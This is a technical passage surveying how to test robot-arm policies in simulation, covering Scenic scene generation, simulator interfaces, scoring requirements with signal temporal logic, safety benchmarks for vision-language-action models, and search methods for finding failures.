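| Success | 74 | The cube ended up in the right tray |
| Perception fault | 13 | An arm hid the cube, or the cube was partly out of the camera's view |
| No path | 8 | The cube was too far from the gripper or too close to the arm's base |
| Poor grip | 5 | The cube lay against a corner of the tray |

All 100 scenes satisfied the program, so each failure indicates either a weakness in the controller or a condition the tester forgot to write down. It isn't obvious which explains the eight runs without a path. The controller always approached the cube from above, and an arm that could also reach in from the side might have succeeded in some of them. If none of the eight was physically possible, the fair success rate would be 74 out of 92, or 80%.

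### How Scenic 3 handles the same problem

Scenic 3 keeps rejection sampling but makes it faster. Its `on` specifier sets an object's height from the surface, so no samples are rejected for having the wrong height. When compiling a program, Scenic also prunes parts of the sample space that cannot satisfy the requirements. Checking for collisions between exact meshes still takes a lot of computation, so Vin and colleagues added quick tests that settle the simple cases first. They report that these tests make sampling between 10 and 1,000 times faster.

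Scenic 3's exact meshes are an advantage in a kitchen. *ProbRobScene* describes both objects and regions by half-spaces, so a bowl becomes a solid block and nothing can lie inside it. Scenic 3 handles the hollow correctly, but it may need a great many random draws to fit six pieces of fruit in the bowl without overlaps.

A tester can often avoid those wasted draws by doing the erosion by hand. The knife program already does this by ending its y range half a knife's length short of the counter's edge. For a cube parallel to the tray's sides, `Range(-0.15, 0.15)` and `Range(-0.1, 0.1)` always give a position that fits. Drawing from the whole tray and adding a `require` line would give the same distribution but waste half the draws.

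### Connecting a program to a simulator

A valid scene is only a list of objects with their positions, angles and other properties. Running it requires an interface to a particular simulator, and the first part of that interface is a library of objects. According to Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators*, the library also contains the actions that robots and people can take and a workspace, which specifies where objects may be. The made-up `kitchen` library in the knife program is an example of such a library.

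A translation layer then creates each object in the simulator. For the knife, it must find the mesh file, convert the position and angles to the simulator's conventions, and supply physical properties such as mass and friction, which the Scenic program doesn't specify. These properties affect grasping, so two translation layers that supply different values could give different results for the same program.

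During the run, the interface passes actions to the simulator and reads the new state of every object. At the end, Scenic provides the positions at every step, the actions, the reason the run ended and any recorded quantities, such as the distance between the knife and the hand.

The interface can also save a run and replay it later, which helps in examining a counterexample. A replay can differ from the original if the simulator is not fully deterministic, and when a gripper barely holds an object, a tiny difference may determine whether it slips. Scenic can check the replay against the original at every step. This check is off by default because it needs about 100 bytes per object per step, but the knife task, with six objects and ten steps a second, needs only about 120 kB per run. The tester has to switch the check on before the original run because it uses values saved during that run.

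### How mature the links are

Most of the available interfaces are for driving. Webots is the only general-purpose robot simulator listed in Scenic's *Supported Simulators*. Vin and colleagues used it for their robot vacuum, and Torfah and colleagues used it for their Franka arm. Separate projects have built interfaces to the simulators that robotics researchers use more often, and these interfaces vary widely in what they can do.

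*GzScenic* (Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley, 2021) connects the Scenic language to Gazebo, a simulator that many developers use with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a standard set of software for robots. The tester lists the models to use, and GzScenic computes a bounding rectangle for each from its collision shapes. Scenic arranges the rectangles, and GzScenic writes the result to a file that Gazebo can load. In the paper's example, the tool furnished an 8 by 8 m walled area with tables, a bookshelf and a lamp for a mobile robot called Fetch. GzScenic can also generate waypoints for a mission, but the tester has to write the code that sends the robot to them.

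GzScenic generates only static scenes and relies on the older, two-dimensional version of Scenic. It treats a hoop as a solid square, so nothing can be placed inside it. To put a cube on a table, the tester has to turn off collision checking for both and set the cube's height by hand. These limits make it unsuitable for testing much of what a robot arm does, although it could still generate rooms for a robot to drive through.

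A two-way link between Scenic and a simulator came later. In spring 2024, the Scenic team was working on one for Gazebo and ROS, according to *Community Meeting*, an announcement for Gazebo users (caguero, 2024). That October, Torfah and colleagues presented a version in which Scenic sends messages through ROS to place objects and trigger actions, and Gazebo returns the state of the world. They used it to test Toyota's Human Support Robot, which had to drive through corridors with varying arrangements of chairs to fetch a bottle of water. The robot sometimes failed to avoid chairs when moving backwards, and sometimes struggled to plan a path.

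Their test with the box on the bed used another simulator, Meta's Habitat, and shows that one program can coordinate a robot under test (Spot), a person and a second robot (Fetch). The presentation gives no failure counts for the Toyota or Habitat test, so both tests are best read as demonstrations that the connection works.

RoboSuite, a framework for simulated manipulation built on the physics engine MuJoCo, is better suited to testing robot arms. *Introducing Scenic-RoboSuite Interface* (Mandi, 2025) describes the start of a student project, mentored by two of Scenic's developers, to connect RoboSuite to Scenic. In June 2025 the interface could place objects in RoboSuite but could not get information back. By July, information flowed both ways. Scenic issues actions one at a time, while RoboSuite expects all the robots' commands together at each step, so the interface collects the actions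 before sending them.

By September the project had a working prototype, described in UCSC OSPO's *probabilistic programming* (2026), a collection of project pages from the open-source office at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The hardest problem was that Scenic needs the shapes of objects before it can arrange them, but RoboSuite requires a complete scene before it builds anything. The interface builds a temporary RoboSuite scene, extracts the shapes, gives them to Scenic, and then builds the real scene.

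The prototype runs tasks with one arm, picks up and places objects consistently, and accepts custom objects and rooms. Tasks with two arms work in controlled scenarios. The project describes the prototype as "not yet production-ready". Some features still work only intermittently, and velocity tracking is incomplete, so a requirement limiting the knife's speed near a hand might lack reliable data.

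The example program published with the prototype also contains a mistake. It is supposed to give the cube a different position in each run, but it sets each coordinate with `Uniform(-0.2, 0.2)`. In Scenic, `Uniform` picks one of the listed values, while `Range` samples from the whole interval between them. The two coordinates therefore allow only four combinations, and a policy could pass every run without being tested with the cube near the middle.

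None of these newer interfaces seems to have become a standard part of Scenic. The release notes for Scenic 3.1.0 list a new interface to MetaDrive, another driving simulator, but none to Gazebo, Habitat or RoboSuite. The two new simulators suggested in UCSC OSPO's January 2026 list of possible student projects were also for driving. A team that wants to test an arm with Scenic can use Webots, try the RoboSuite prototype, or build its own interface.

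### Using generated homes as layouts

Writing a whole home by hand as a scenario program would take a long time, so a tester may prefer to start from a generated one. *RoboHome* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) furnishes real floor plans with furniture models at their original sizes. Its generator reserves space for doors and drawers to open and checks that a robot can reach every room from the entrance. It produced a usable home in 55 of 60 attempts, compared with 38 for Holodeck and 29 for EmbodiedGen V2, two earlier generators.

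The researchers have built a library of more than 20,000 homes in this way, which they plan to release after a licence review. They export the homes to Nvidia's Isaac Sim with a list of the objects in each, so a tester who uses Scenic would still need to connect it to these exports. It might be sensible to keep each home fixed and let a scenario program vary the knife, the cup and the person, since generating a home takes a median of 14 minutes and moving a knife takes almost no time.

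Generators like RoboHome are likely to produce homes that are tidier than real ones. After RoboHome finds a layout that works, it keeps searching for one with better clearances, such as room to pull out a chair. This is reasonable for producing training data, but falsification also requires homes with obstacles, such as a chair left in the way.

### Common faults in generated scenes

The simplest fault is two objects that overlap at the start. The physics engine then pushes them apart, sometimes hard enough to throw one across the room, and the robot fails because its task is no longer possible. In homes produced by EmbodiedGen V2, 15.9% of objects were in collision, compared with 0.2% for RoboHome. Scenic lets a simulator interface report an error when it can't create an object because another is in the way, but whoever writes the interface must implement this check.

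Overlaps can also appear in scenes that passed an exact check, because the simulator may use simpler shapes than the sampler. By default, MuJoCo fills in the hollows of a mesh when it computes contacts. A drawer loaded as a single mesh therefore becomes a solid block, and a knife that Scenic correctly placed inside it starts the run embedded in the block. Building the drawer from separate panels avoids this.

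Objects may also start out of balance or in mid-air. GzScenic's instructions for putting a cube on a table position the cube at the table's height plus the cube's full height. If that position refers to the cube's centre, the cube starts half its own height above the table. A 5 cm cube would then fall 2.5 cm and hit the table at about 0.7 m/s, and it might bounce or roll before the robot reached it.

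To catch such cases, a tester can run the simulation for about a second before the policy takes control, and discard any scene in which something moves more than a centimetre. If smaller movements are acceptable, the tester should recheck the program's requirements afterwards, because a knife that has slid a few millimetres may no longer satisfy them. It also makes sense to save the settled scene, so that a replay starts from the same state the policy faced.

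Unreachable targets are harder to detect, because a scene can be physically valid and still make the task impossible. When Zhang and colleagues turned off their rules for arranging furniture and kept only the boundary and collision checks, the geometry remained 99% valid, but the share of attempts that produced a fully valid home fell from 95% to 25%, with faults such as a television blocking a doorway. Even with all the rules on, a robot could reach 97.7% of the rooms but had room to stand and work at only 73.2% of the places where it might need to use something. The standard check also assumes a robot with a radius of 0.175 m, which is smaller than any of the three robots in the study, so some homes that pass may still be too narrow for them.

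Discarding every scene in which the robot finds no path can hide real failures. If Spot's navigation software cannot plan a route through a gap that is wide enough, the fault lies with the robot. The test for reachability should therefore not depend on the software under test.

One option is to have a different controller, with access to information that the policy lacks, attempt the task first. Zhang and colleagues generated their training data with scripted programs that read the exact position of every object from the simulator and could retry a failed step. On the task of putting something in a fridge, the script succeeded from 67% of new starting states, while the best of three learned policies succeeded in 35% of its trials. Wherever the script succeeds, the task is possible, so an impossible scene does not explain a policy's failure from the same starting state. The remaining third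 are harder to interpret, since a better script might have solved some of them.

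## Stating the requirement so that failure can be measured

Each run of the knife task records where everything was at each time step. Before a search can use this record, the tester has to write the requirements so that a program can score the record against them. Falsification tools typically use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time. An STL formula shows whether a run met the requirement and by what margin, called the robustness.

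### The operators and how they score

The smallest STL formula compares a measured quantity with a limit. If d is the distance in metres between the blade and the hand, then d > 0.15 is a formula. Testers build larger formulas with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators that apply over a time window written in square brackets. The definitions below are the standard ones given in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019).

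| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| x > c | The quantity x exceeds c | x − c |
| not φ | φ does not hold | Minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | Both hold | The lower of the two |
| φ or ψ | At least one holds | The higher of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | φ always holds in the window | The lowest value of φ in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment in the window | The highest value of φ in the window |
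| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ becomes true in the window, and φ holds until then | For each moment, the lower of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then; the highest of these results counts |

"Always" connects every moment with "and", so one bad moment breaks the requirement and the worst moment sets the score. "Eventually" connects them with "or", so the best moment sets the score. Testers write "if φ, then ψ" as "(not φ) or ψ". A negative score means the requirement was violated, and a score of exactly zero doesn't show whether it was.

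### Scoring the knife task

The safety rule G[0,20](d > 0.15) requires the blade to stay more than 0.15 m from the hand from 0 to 20 seconds. Suppose the distance is 0.60, 0.35, 0.19, 0.27 and 0.50 m at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds. Subtracting 0.15 from each distance gives margins of 0.45, 0.20, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.35. The lowest margin is the score, so the run passes by 0.04 m, or 4 cm. If the third distance had been 0.10 m, the score would have been −0.05 and the run would have been a counterexample. A real monitor takes a reading at every simulation step, because a hand moving at half a metre per second can approach the blade and withdraw within five seconds. The lowest margin also identifies when the run came closest to failing, here at 10 seconds, and some language-model search methods use such critical moments to decide what to change next.

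The other requirement is that the knife reaches the drawer in time. Let c be the gap between the knife and the nearest wall of the drawer, counted as negative while any part of the knife is outside. The formula is F[0,20](c > 0). If the largest value of c in that interval is 0.03 m, this requirement has a margin of 0.03.

The full requirement joins the two with "and", so its score is the lower of 0.04 and 0.03, which is 0.03.

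This score measures only distance. A knife gets the same 0.03 whether it reaches a given spot in the drawer after 5 seconds or 19. Other definitions of robustness measure how long before the deadline an event occurs, and suit a time limit better.

### When one requirement hides another

The combined score of 0.03 comes entirely from the drawer. If the search changes when the person reaches, and the blade's closest approach to the hand drops from 0.60 m to 0.19 m, the run is far more dangerous, but the combined score is still 0.03, so the search doesn't favour it. Landing the knife a centimetre closer to the drawer wall does lower the score, to 0.02, so the search will look for runs in which the knife is badly centred.

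This would happen in most successful runs. A knife 29 cm long in a drawer 40 cm deep can't be more than 5.5 cm from the nearest wall, so the drawer's margin never exceeds 0.055. The hand's margin can be ten times as large, and it affects the combined score only when the blade comes within about 20 cm of the hand.

Task failures could end the search before it tests whether the robot is safe around a hand. If the arm leaves the knife on the counter 0.4 m from the drawer, the combined score is −0.4, however far away the hand was. Policies that often fail to finish would produce many such runs.

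Differences in units have the same effect. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini call this the scale problem and illustrate it with a car that must go faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment the score is the higher of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. The first number is typically in the thousands and the second in the tens, so the score usually depends only on the engine term. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance worse, because the limit would become 240,000. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) also treats the scale problem as a general obstacle in falsification.

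A robot arm's requirements mix metres with newtons, so when the combined score is the smallest margin, a distance margin can easily determine it alone. If the arm may press with at most 140 N and presses with 100 N, the force margin is 40. If the distance margin is 0.04, the force doesn't affect the combined score until it comes within 0.04 N of its limit.

### Separate scores, rescaling and priorities

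The simplest remedy is to keep the scores separate and run one search for each requirement. This works because the requirements are joined by "and", so a run that violates either one violates the whole. However, the searches have to share the simulation time.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini divide that time automatically. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler finding out which of several slot machines pays best. In each round, their algorithm picks one requirement and tries to lower that score alone. It favours the requirement whose score has fallen by the largest fraction so far, but occasionally tries the others. If the hand's margin has fallen from 0.45 to 0.04 and the drawer's from 0.05 to 0.03, the fractions are 0.91 and 0.40, so the algorithm spends most of the next rounds on the hand. The fractions have no units, and in tests on simulated car components,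 changing the units made almost no difference to the method. It also did better than the falsification tool Breach, even on benchmarks that suffer little from the scale problem.

A tester can instead rescale the margins before combining them. Dividing the hand's margin by 0.45 and the drawer's by 0.055, roughly the largest value each can take, gives 0.09 and 0.55. The combined score is now the hand's 0.09, the lower of the two, so the hand's margin guides the search. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so every verdict stays the same. But the tester has to choose the divisors, and the higher score still has no effect on the combined score.

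Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, used a formula in which both scores count. If a run meets two requirements with margins x and y, the combined score is

1 / (1/x + 1/y).

In the knife task, when the hand's margin shrinks from 0.45 to 0.04 and the drawer's stays at 0.03, the score falls from 0.028 to 0.017. The score now reflects the blade approaching the hand, even though the drawer's margin is lower throughout. However, when the formula combines many moments of a run, a run that comes very close to a violation can score better than a safer run if it also has a long stretch with large margins. In the researchers' benchmarks, neither this version nor the usual minimum was always better.

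Rescaling cannot account for a cut hand being worse than a knife left on the counter, but priorities can. The tester ranks the requirements and compares two runs on the first requirement, using the second only if the runs are nearly equal on the first. Low-ranked requirements may then get hardly any testing. Eddeland and colleagues use a related idea for "if–then" requirements. For a rule such as "if the hand is over the counter, the blade must move slowly," they multiply the robustness of the "if" part by a constant, which steers the search toward getting the hand over the counter before looking for a fast blade.

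For the knife task, separate scores are probably the best default, since a developer will want to know which requirement failed anyway.

### The signals a requirement needs

A monitor can use the simulation's exact state, including information that the policy never receives. Different requirements need different signals, and some guide a search much better than others.

| Requirement | Signals | How the score behaves |
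|---|---|---|
| The blade stays 0.15 m from the hand | Positions, angles and shapes of both | Changes smoothly |
| The knife ends up in the drawer | Pose of the knife, how far the drawer is open | Changes smoothly |
| The arm never presses with more than 140 N | Contact forces | Stays at 140 until the first touch |
| The gripper lets go of the knife | Contact between fingers and knife | Has only two values |

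The last two rows give flat scores. If 50 runs all end with the knife still in the gripper, all 50 get the same score. The scores then don't show which runs nearly succeeded, and the search can do little better than draw scenes at random. Eddeland and colleagues describe how a tester can cause this by accident. A requirement that limits both a car's speed and its engine speed has many possible scores, but only two if the tester records just the final true-or-false output of the check.

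The remedy is to score a continuous quantity related to the event. Before the first touch, the monitor can use the distance between the arm and the nearest object instead of the contact force. For the gripper, it can use the gap between the fingertips and the knife. These substitutes can mislead, since two grasps may have the same gap when only one is about to slip.

Each simulator stores its signals differently, so extracting them takes work. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that lists the signals available in a scene and scores STL requirements on them while the policy runs. It connects to nine simulators and benchmarks, including LIBERO, RoboCasa and Isaac Lab. A single rule can cover many signals. For example, one line limiting contact force creates a separate monitor for every contact between the robot and another body. Because the tool scores a run before it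 has ended, its time operators refer to the past, so "always" becomes "throughout the last second". In a comparison on 36 tasks, monitoring lengthened the control loop by 17.6% on average and never changed the robot's actions.

### What the margins revealed about success rates

Mensah and Kress-Gazit rewrote the success criteria of existing benchmarks as signal temporal logic (STL) formulas and examined the margins by which runs met or missed them. They ran four vision-language-action (VLA) models 50 times on each of 40 LIBERO tasks, and three models on 25 starting layouts of a bowl-stacking task from the RoboDojo benchmark.

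In one LIBERO task, the robot had to put two mugs on two plates. The benchmark accepts a mug if its centre is less than 30 mm from the centre of the plate. VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and π0.5 in 45. In all five of π0.5's failures, both mugs were standing on their plates and the miss was within 4 mm of the limit. Anyone judging by the instruction would have passed these runs, and the two models would have tied.

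Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 47 of 50 runs on the same task, but the benchmark stops a run as soon as the goal is met. When the policy continued for one more second and the goal had to hold throughout, only 16 of the 47 runs passed. In one of the runs that failed, the gripper was still holding the mug when the mug touched the plate, and then lifted it again by 26.5 mm.

In the bowl-stacking task, the benchmark gave each of π0.5's six failures 15 points out of 100, but the separate margins distinguished three kinds of failure. In one run, the bowls were stacked properly but the arms had not returned to their starting position. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four runs had both faults.

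Requirements can also cover behaviour that the benchmark ignores. In a task that involved turning on a stove, Mensah and Kress-Gazit limited the force on the robot to 140 N, a value taken from an international specification for robots that work near people. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded this limit in 42 of 49 successful runs and π0.5 in 47 of 50, always while pressing the stove's button. Most violations were brief peaks. A more tolerant rule allowed up to 280 N, provided that the force dropped back below 140 N within half a second. Only 15 of the OpenVLA-OFT runs and 12 of the π0.5 runs violated it. A violation rate can therefore depend heavily on how the rule is worded. These rates don't measure danger to people, since the robot was pressing a button.

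These examples show that a tester should look at the runs with margins close to zero before trusting the success rate. The researchers picked the examples because they were instructive, so they don't establish how often the success rate is misleading across all 40 tasks.

### Rules about the order of events

Some safety rules concern what happened earlier in a run. For example, a robot that has touched raw meat must be sanitised before it touches a clean bowl, and measuring the final scene cannot show whether it was. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) expresses ten such rules in linear temporal logic over finite traces. This logic uses the same time operators as STL, but applies them to statements that are either true or false at each step. "Eventually" means before the end of the run.

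Their rule for a stable grasp is

G(grasped → (stable U released)).

Whenever the robot grasps an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it. The tool turns each rule into a monitor, which is a small state machine. For this rule, the monitor starts in a waiting state, leaves it when a grasp begins, and returns to it after a clean release. If the grasp becomes unstable first, the monitor moves to a "violated" state. An ordinary monitor would stay there for the rest of the run, but Huang and colleagues reset theirs once the robot has recovered, so they can count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts.

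Counting violations alone would favour policies that do very little, since a robot that never picks up an object can't drop one. The researchers therefore divide the number of violations by the number of opportunities. Each grasp, for example, is one opportunity to violate the grasp rule.

They tested seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 household tasks from RoboCasa365, though not every policy ran on both, and ran each policy 50 times per task. On LIBERO, policies that succeeded more often had fewer violations per opportunity, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365 the correlation was +0.66, and the most capable policies had the most violations per opportunity. But only five policies ran on RoboCasa365, and the correlation there was not statistically significant. The result is good evidence that success doesn't guarantee safety, but weak evidence that capable policies are generally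 less safe.

The differences between tasks were clearer. On RoboCasa365, violations rose from about 0.03 per opportunity in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, except in tasks that involved plating and serving food. In those tasks, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 across all runs, and some policies seem to reach the goal through unsafe contact.

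*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 200 tasks in which success and safety are separate. In one family, the robot has to close a jar before lifting it. In another, it has to take an object from a crowded table without knocking anything over. Each task has five versions, which differ in details such as the background or the wording of the instruction but keep the same safety rule. At every simulation step, a monitor evaluates true-or-false statements using physical quantities such as contacts and positions, and records which rule, if any, the robot has broken. No language model judges the run. The run continues after a violation, so a robot that breaks a safety rule can still complete the task.

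For the jar rule, Peng and colleagues use a weaker form of "until" that doesn't require the jar ever to be closed. With the STL version in the table above, "not lifted until closed" requires the jar to be closed at some point, so a robot that did nothing would break the safety rule. The weaker form is sensible because an idle robot has failed at its task but has harmed nothing.

Idle robots create a different problem because they look safe. Across more than 23,000 runs, models without training on these tasks appeared safe 78–83% of the time, but they broke a rule in 30–54% of the runs in which they touched a relevant object. The overall violation rate is the share of runs with such contact multiplied by the violation rate in those runs. For π0.5, training on safe demonstrations raised the share of runs with contact from 41% to 84% and lowered the violation rate in those runs from 54% to 21%,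 so the overall rate fell from about 22% to 18%. For π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%, even though the trained model had a lower violation rate in runs with contact.

After training, between 6% and 21% of each model's successful runs still broke a safety rule. The trained versions of π0 and π0.5 completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of its runs and π0.5 in 17.5%.

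Both benchmarks use true-or-false rules, which work well for counting violations but give a search the flat scores described above. For a search, a tester can often compute a margin from the physical quantity that the rule checks. For example, Mensah and Kress-Gazit score how upright a bowl is by subtracting its tilt from 45 degrees, so a bowl tilted by 40 degrees has a margin of 5 degrees.

### Generating the check from the instruction

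Writing rules by hand becomes impractical when a robot accepts hundreds of instructions. Li and colleagues derive STL formulas from a program that describes the task. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) starts from the instruction and uses language models and a robotics model to write the check.

MANGO first breaks a set of sample instructions into reusable steps such as "open", "pick up" and "place in". For each step, it then writes a test using the simulator's existing functions, such as one that reports whether an object is inside a container. Finally, it combines these tests into a check for a particular instruction. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the robot must open the fridge and pick up the bottle, in either order, then place the bottle inside, and then close the fridge. At each of the three stages, one model proposes an output, others check it for specific faults,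 and another accepts it or sends it back for correction.

Valle and colleagues tested MANGO on ten LIBERO tasks and 24 tasks for a simulated humanoid. The simulator could run 79% of the generated checks for LIBERO and 93% of those for the humanoid. The checks that could run agreed with the benchmarks' hand-written ones on 91% of 2,814 runs.

On the humanoid tasks, the generated checks reported 158 failures where the hand-written checks had reported a pass. In 85 of these cases, MANGO had filled in a function's parameters incorrectly. In some others, the generated check was right. For example, a robot put a bottle down outside a cabinet, and closing the door then pushed it in. The hand-written check passed the run because it tested only the final state.

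The generated checks also passed 97 humanoid runs that the hand-written ones had failed. In 48 of them, all from one task, an object landed in a container and then bounced out. Valle and colleagues attribute the bouncing to the simulated physics, since a real object would not have bounced like that. But a stricter requirement, that the object must still be in the container a second later, would have failed those runs.

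The generated checks report which step went wrong as well as whether the task succeeded. They identified the right step in 78% of 336 failures that the researchers reviewed on video. The figure was 50% at first, because two of the simulator's functions were faulty. One of them tested whether an object had been lifted by checking its height above the floor, so objects resting on a table could count as lifted.

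Counting completed steps could also help a search. The fridge task would have five possible scores, from zero to four steps, instead of two, though that is still coarse. But the checks cover only what the instruction asks for. An instruction to put a knife in a drawer doesn't mention a hand, so a tester would still have to add the safety rule.

### Comparing two runs

Metamorphic testing doesn't require a definition of success. The tester runs the robot twice, changing something between the runs, and checks whether the behaviour changed as it should. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to VLA models, using five kinds of change.

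| Change between the runs | Expected effect on the gripper's path |
|---|---|
| A synonym for the verb ("grab" for "pick") | None |
| An extra object, 0.1 m from the target | None |
| Brighter or darker light | None |
| A negated instruction ("don't pick the apple") | A clearly different path, or no movement |
| A different position for the target object | A shift roughly in proportion to the move |

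The Fréchet distance measures how far apart two paths are. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to vary speed but not to turn back, it is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. When a change to the test should not affect the robot's path, a distance above a chosen threshold between the original path and the new one counts as a violation.

The study covered five VLA models, two simulated robots and four tasks. It applied all five changes to each of 1,864 runs that the ordinary checkers had passed, which gave 9,320 pairs. The table shows how many pairs the ordinary checker, the comparison of paths, or both marked as failures.

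| Threshold | Both | Comparison only | Checker only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,655 | 3,527 | 640 |
| 0.2 m | 2,519 | 1,991 | 1,776 |
| 0.3 m | 1,418 | 882 | 2,877 |

The comparison caught problems that the checkers missed. Two experts reviewed a sample of 192 failures and found that those caught by the comparison were often collisions, jerky movements and needlessly long paths, while those caught by the checkers were mostly unfinished tasks.

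The totals largely reflect how the researchers chose the three thresholds, which they set at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the measured distances. The comparison then marked 77%, 48% and 25% of the pairs, close to what those percentiles would produce for any set of robots. Some violations may also be reasonable behaviour. Adding an object caused the most violations for most combinations of model and task, but a slightly different route may be sensible when the object is 10 cm from the arm's target. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random, so a tester should first repeat an unchanged scene a few times to see how much the path varies by itself.

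The Fréchet distance ignores timing, which is a drawback for the knife task. If the robot follows the same path three seconds later, the distance is zero, but the blade may now touch the hand. The tester could instead compare positions at matching times, or compare the margins by which the two runs meet or break the 0.15 m rule.

A distance between paths gives a search a graded score without any definition of success. It can reveal that a policy is inconsistent, but it can't detect an error that the policy makes in every run. For example, a policy that always carries the blade past the hand at a distance of 5 cm would satisfy all the relations that require no change.

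## Searching for conditions under which the robot fails

The tester has to choose which of the scenario program's scenes to simulate and score against the requirement. The knife program allows infinitely many scenes, and a simulated manipulation run can easily take 20 seconds, so a computer that runs them one at a time completes about 180 an hour. Search methods differ mainly in how much they use earlier scores to pick the next scene.

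The right method also depends on what the tester wants to know. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish falsification, which needs only one failure, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. To look for likely failures, the tester can have the search minimise

c(x) − λ p(x),

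where c(x) is the score of test x, p(x) is its probability density, and λ sets how much the density counts. If people seldom reach for the cup in the first three seconds, this search will prefer failures in which the hand moves later.

### Random and evenly spread scenes

The simplest search draws each scene independently from the scenario program. If a fraction p of the scenes leads to a failure, the chance that n draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 draws, that chance is about 95% if one scene in 100 leads to a failure, but only 3% if one in 10,000 does. Reaching 95% in the second case would take about 30,000 draws, or a week of simulation at 20 seconds each.

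Random draws also leave gaps and clusters. A Halton sequence covers the space more evenly by repeatedly splitting each range. In the knife task, the hand starts to move between 2 and 12 seconds into the run, so the first five start times would be 7, 4.5, 9.5, 3.25 and 8.25 seconds. The sequence splits the next variable's range into thirds instead of halves so that the two variables don't rise and fall together. Neither method uses scores to choose tests, so a tester with enough computers can run all the tests at once.

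Random sampling is a strong baseline for finding failures. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) compared it with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws tests from a bell-shaped distribution, which it repeatedly shifts and stretches towards the lowest scores. The tests made each system's conditions deviate from normal. Random sampling often found more violations, but CMA-ES found violations at smaller deviations. CMA-ES could also find violations in cases where they were too rare for random sampling to find any. A tester who wants many failures may therefore do well with random sampling, but finding the smallest disturbance that causes a failure requires a guided search.

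### Simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method

Simulated annealing explores from one scene at a time. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes how the search starts from a random input, changes it slightly, and runs the system again to check for a violation. If the new score is lower, the search continues from the new input. If the score rises by Δ, the search still moves to the new input with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.

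Suppose the current knife scene scores 0.04 and shifting the knife slightly raises the score to 0.06. At a temperature of 0.02, the search accepts the worse scene with probability exp(−1), or 37%. Once the temperature has dropped to 0.005, the probability is exp(−4), or about 2%. Accepting worse scenes early helps the search leave an area where the blade comes close to the hand but never close enough to count as a failure.

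The method suits graded scores with several low points, but if the valid scenes form disconnected regions, it can get stuck in one of them. The knife program excludes the middle 0.7 m of the counter, so a search that moves the knife a few centimetres at a time can never cross from the right side to the left. The tester would have to start one search on each side.

The cross-entropy method adjusts a whole distribution of scenes. In its usual form, it draws a batch, keeps the scenes with the lowest scores, and shifts the distribution towards them before drawing the next batch. For the hand's delay in the knife task, the search might divide the ten-second range into five two-second buckets, each starting at a probability of 20%. If seven of the ten lowest-scoring runs had a delay between 6 and 8 seconds, the search would raise that bucket's probability towards 70%. Most implementations move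 only partway at each step, perhaps to 45%, so that one unusual batch doesn't determine the whole search.

The computers can run each batch in parallel, and the method works well when failures cluster in one region. It works less well when failures depend on combinations of variables, because VerifAI's version divides the range of each variable into buckets separately. Suppose a policy fails when the knife is on the left and the hand moves early, and also when the knife is on the right and the hand moves late. Left and right then fail equally often overall, as do early and late, so at first no bucket scores better than another. Later batches may drift towards one of the two combinations and miss the other.

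### Surrogate models and Bayesian optimisation

A surrogate model is a fast model, fitted to past test results, that predicts the outcome of tests not yet run. The search can use it to evaluate thousands of scenes in the time one simulation takes, and then simulate only the most promising scene.

Bayesian optimisation usually uses a Gaussian process as its surrogate. For each untested scene, this model predicts a score and a standard deviation, which is small near scenes the search has already run and large far from them. Suppose the model predicts 0.05 for scene A with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.12 for scene B with a standard deviation of 0.08. A common rule ranks scenes by the prediction minus two standard deviations, which gives 0.03 for A and −0.04 for B. The search runs B because it could plausibly produce a violation, even though A has the lower predicted score. It then refits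 the model with the new result.

Bayesian optimisation is most useful when each run takes a lot of time or computation, only a few quantities vary, and similar scenes have similar scores. Elimelech and colleagues warn that users often choose its assumptions for convenience, and that its performance can drop sharply for requirements with several parts because the score no longer varies smoothly. Robot arms add another difficulty, because moving a knife by a millimetre can determine whether the gripper holds it.

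A surrogate can also map how well a policy does across all scenes. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) did this for three simulated arm tasks: reaching, pick-and-place and sliding. After 50 evenly spread runs, the method added up to 200 more at points where the surrogate's estimated error was largest. The resulting surrogate's predictions at 1,000 other points were consistently closer to the true scores than those of models fitted to random or evenly spread runs. Such a map helps a developer decide where to let the robot work, but the method uses some of its runs on scenes that are clearly safe.

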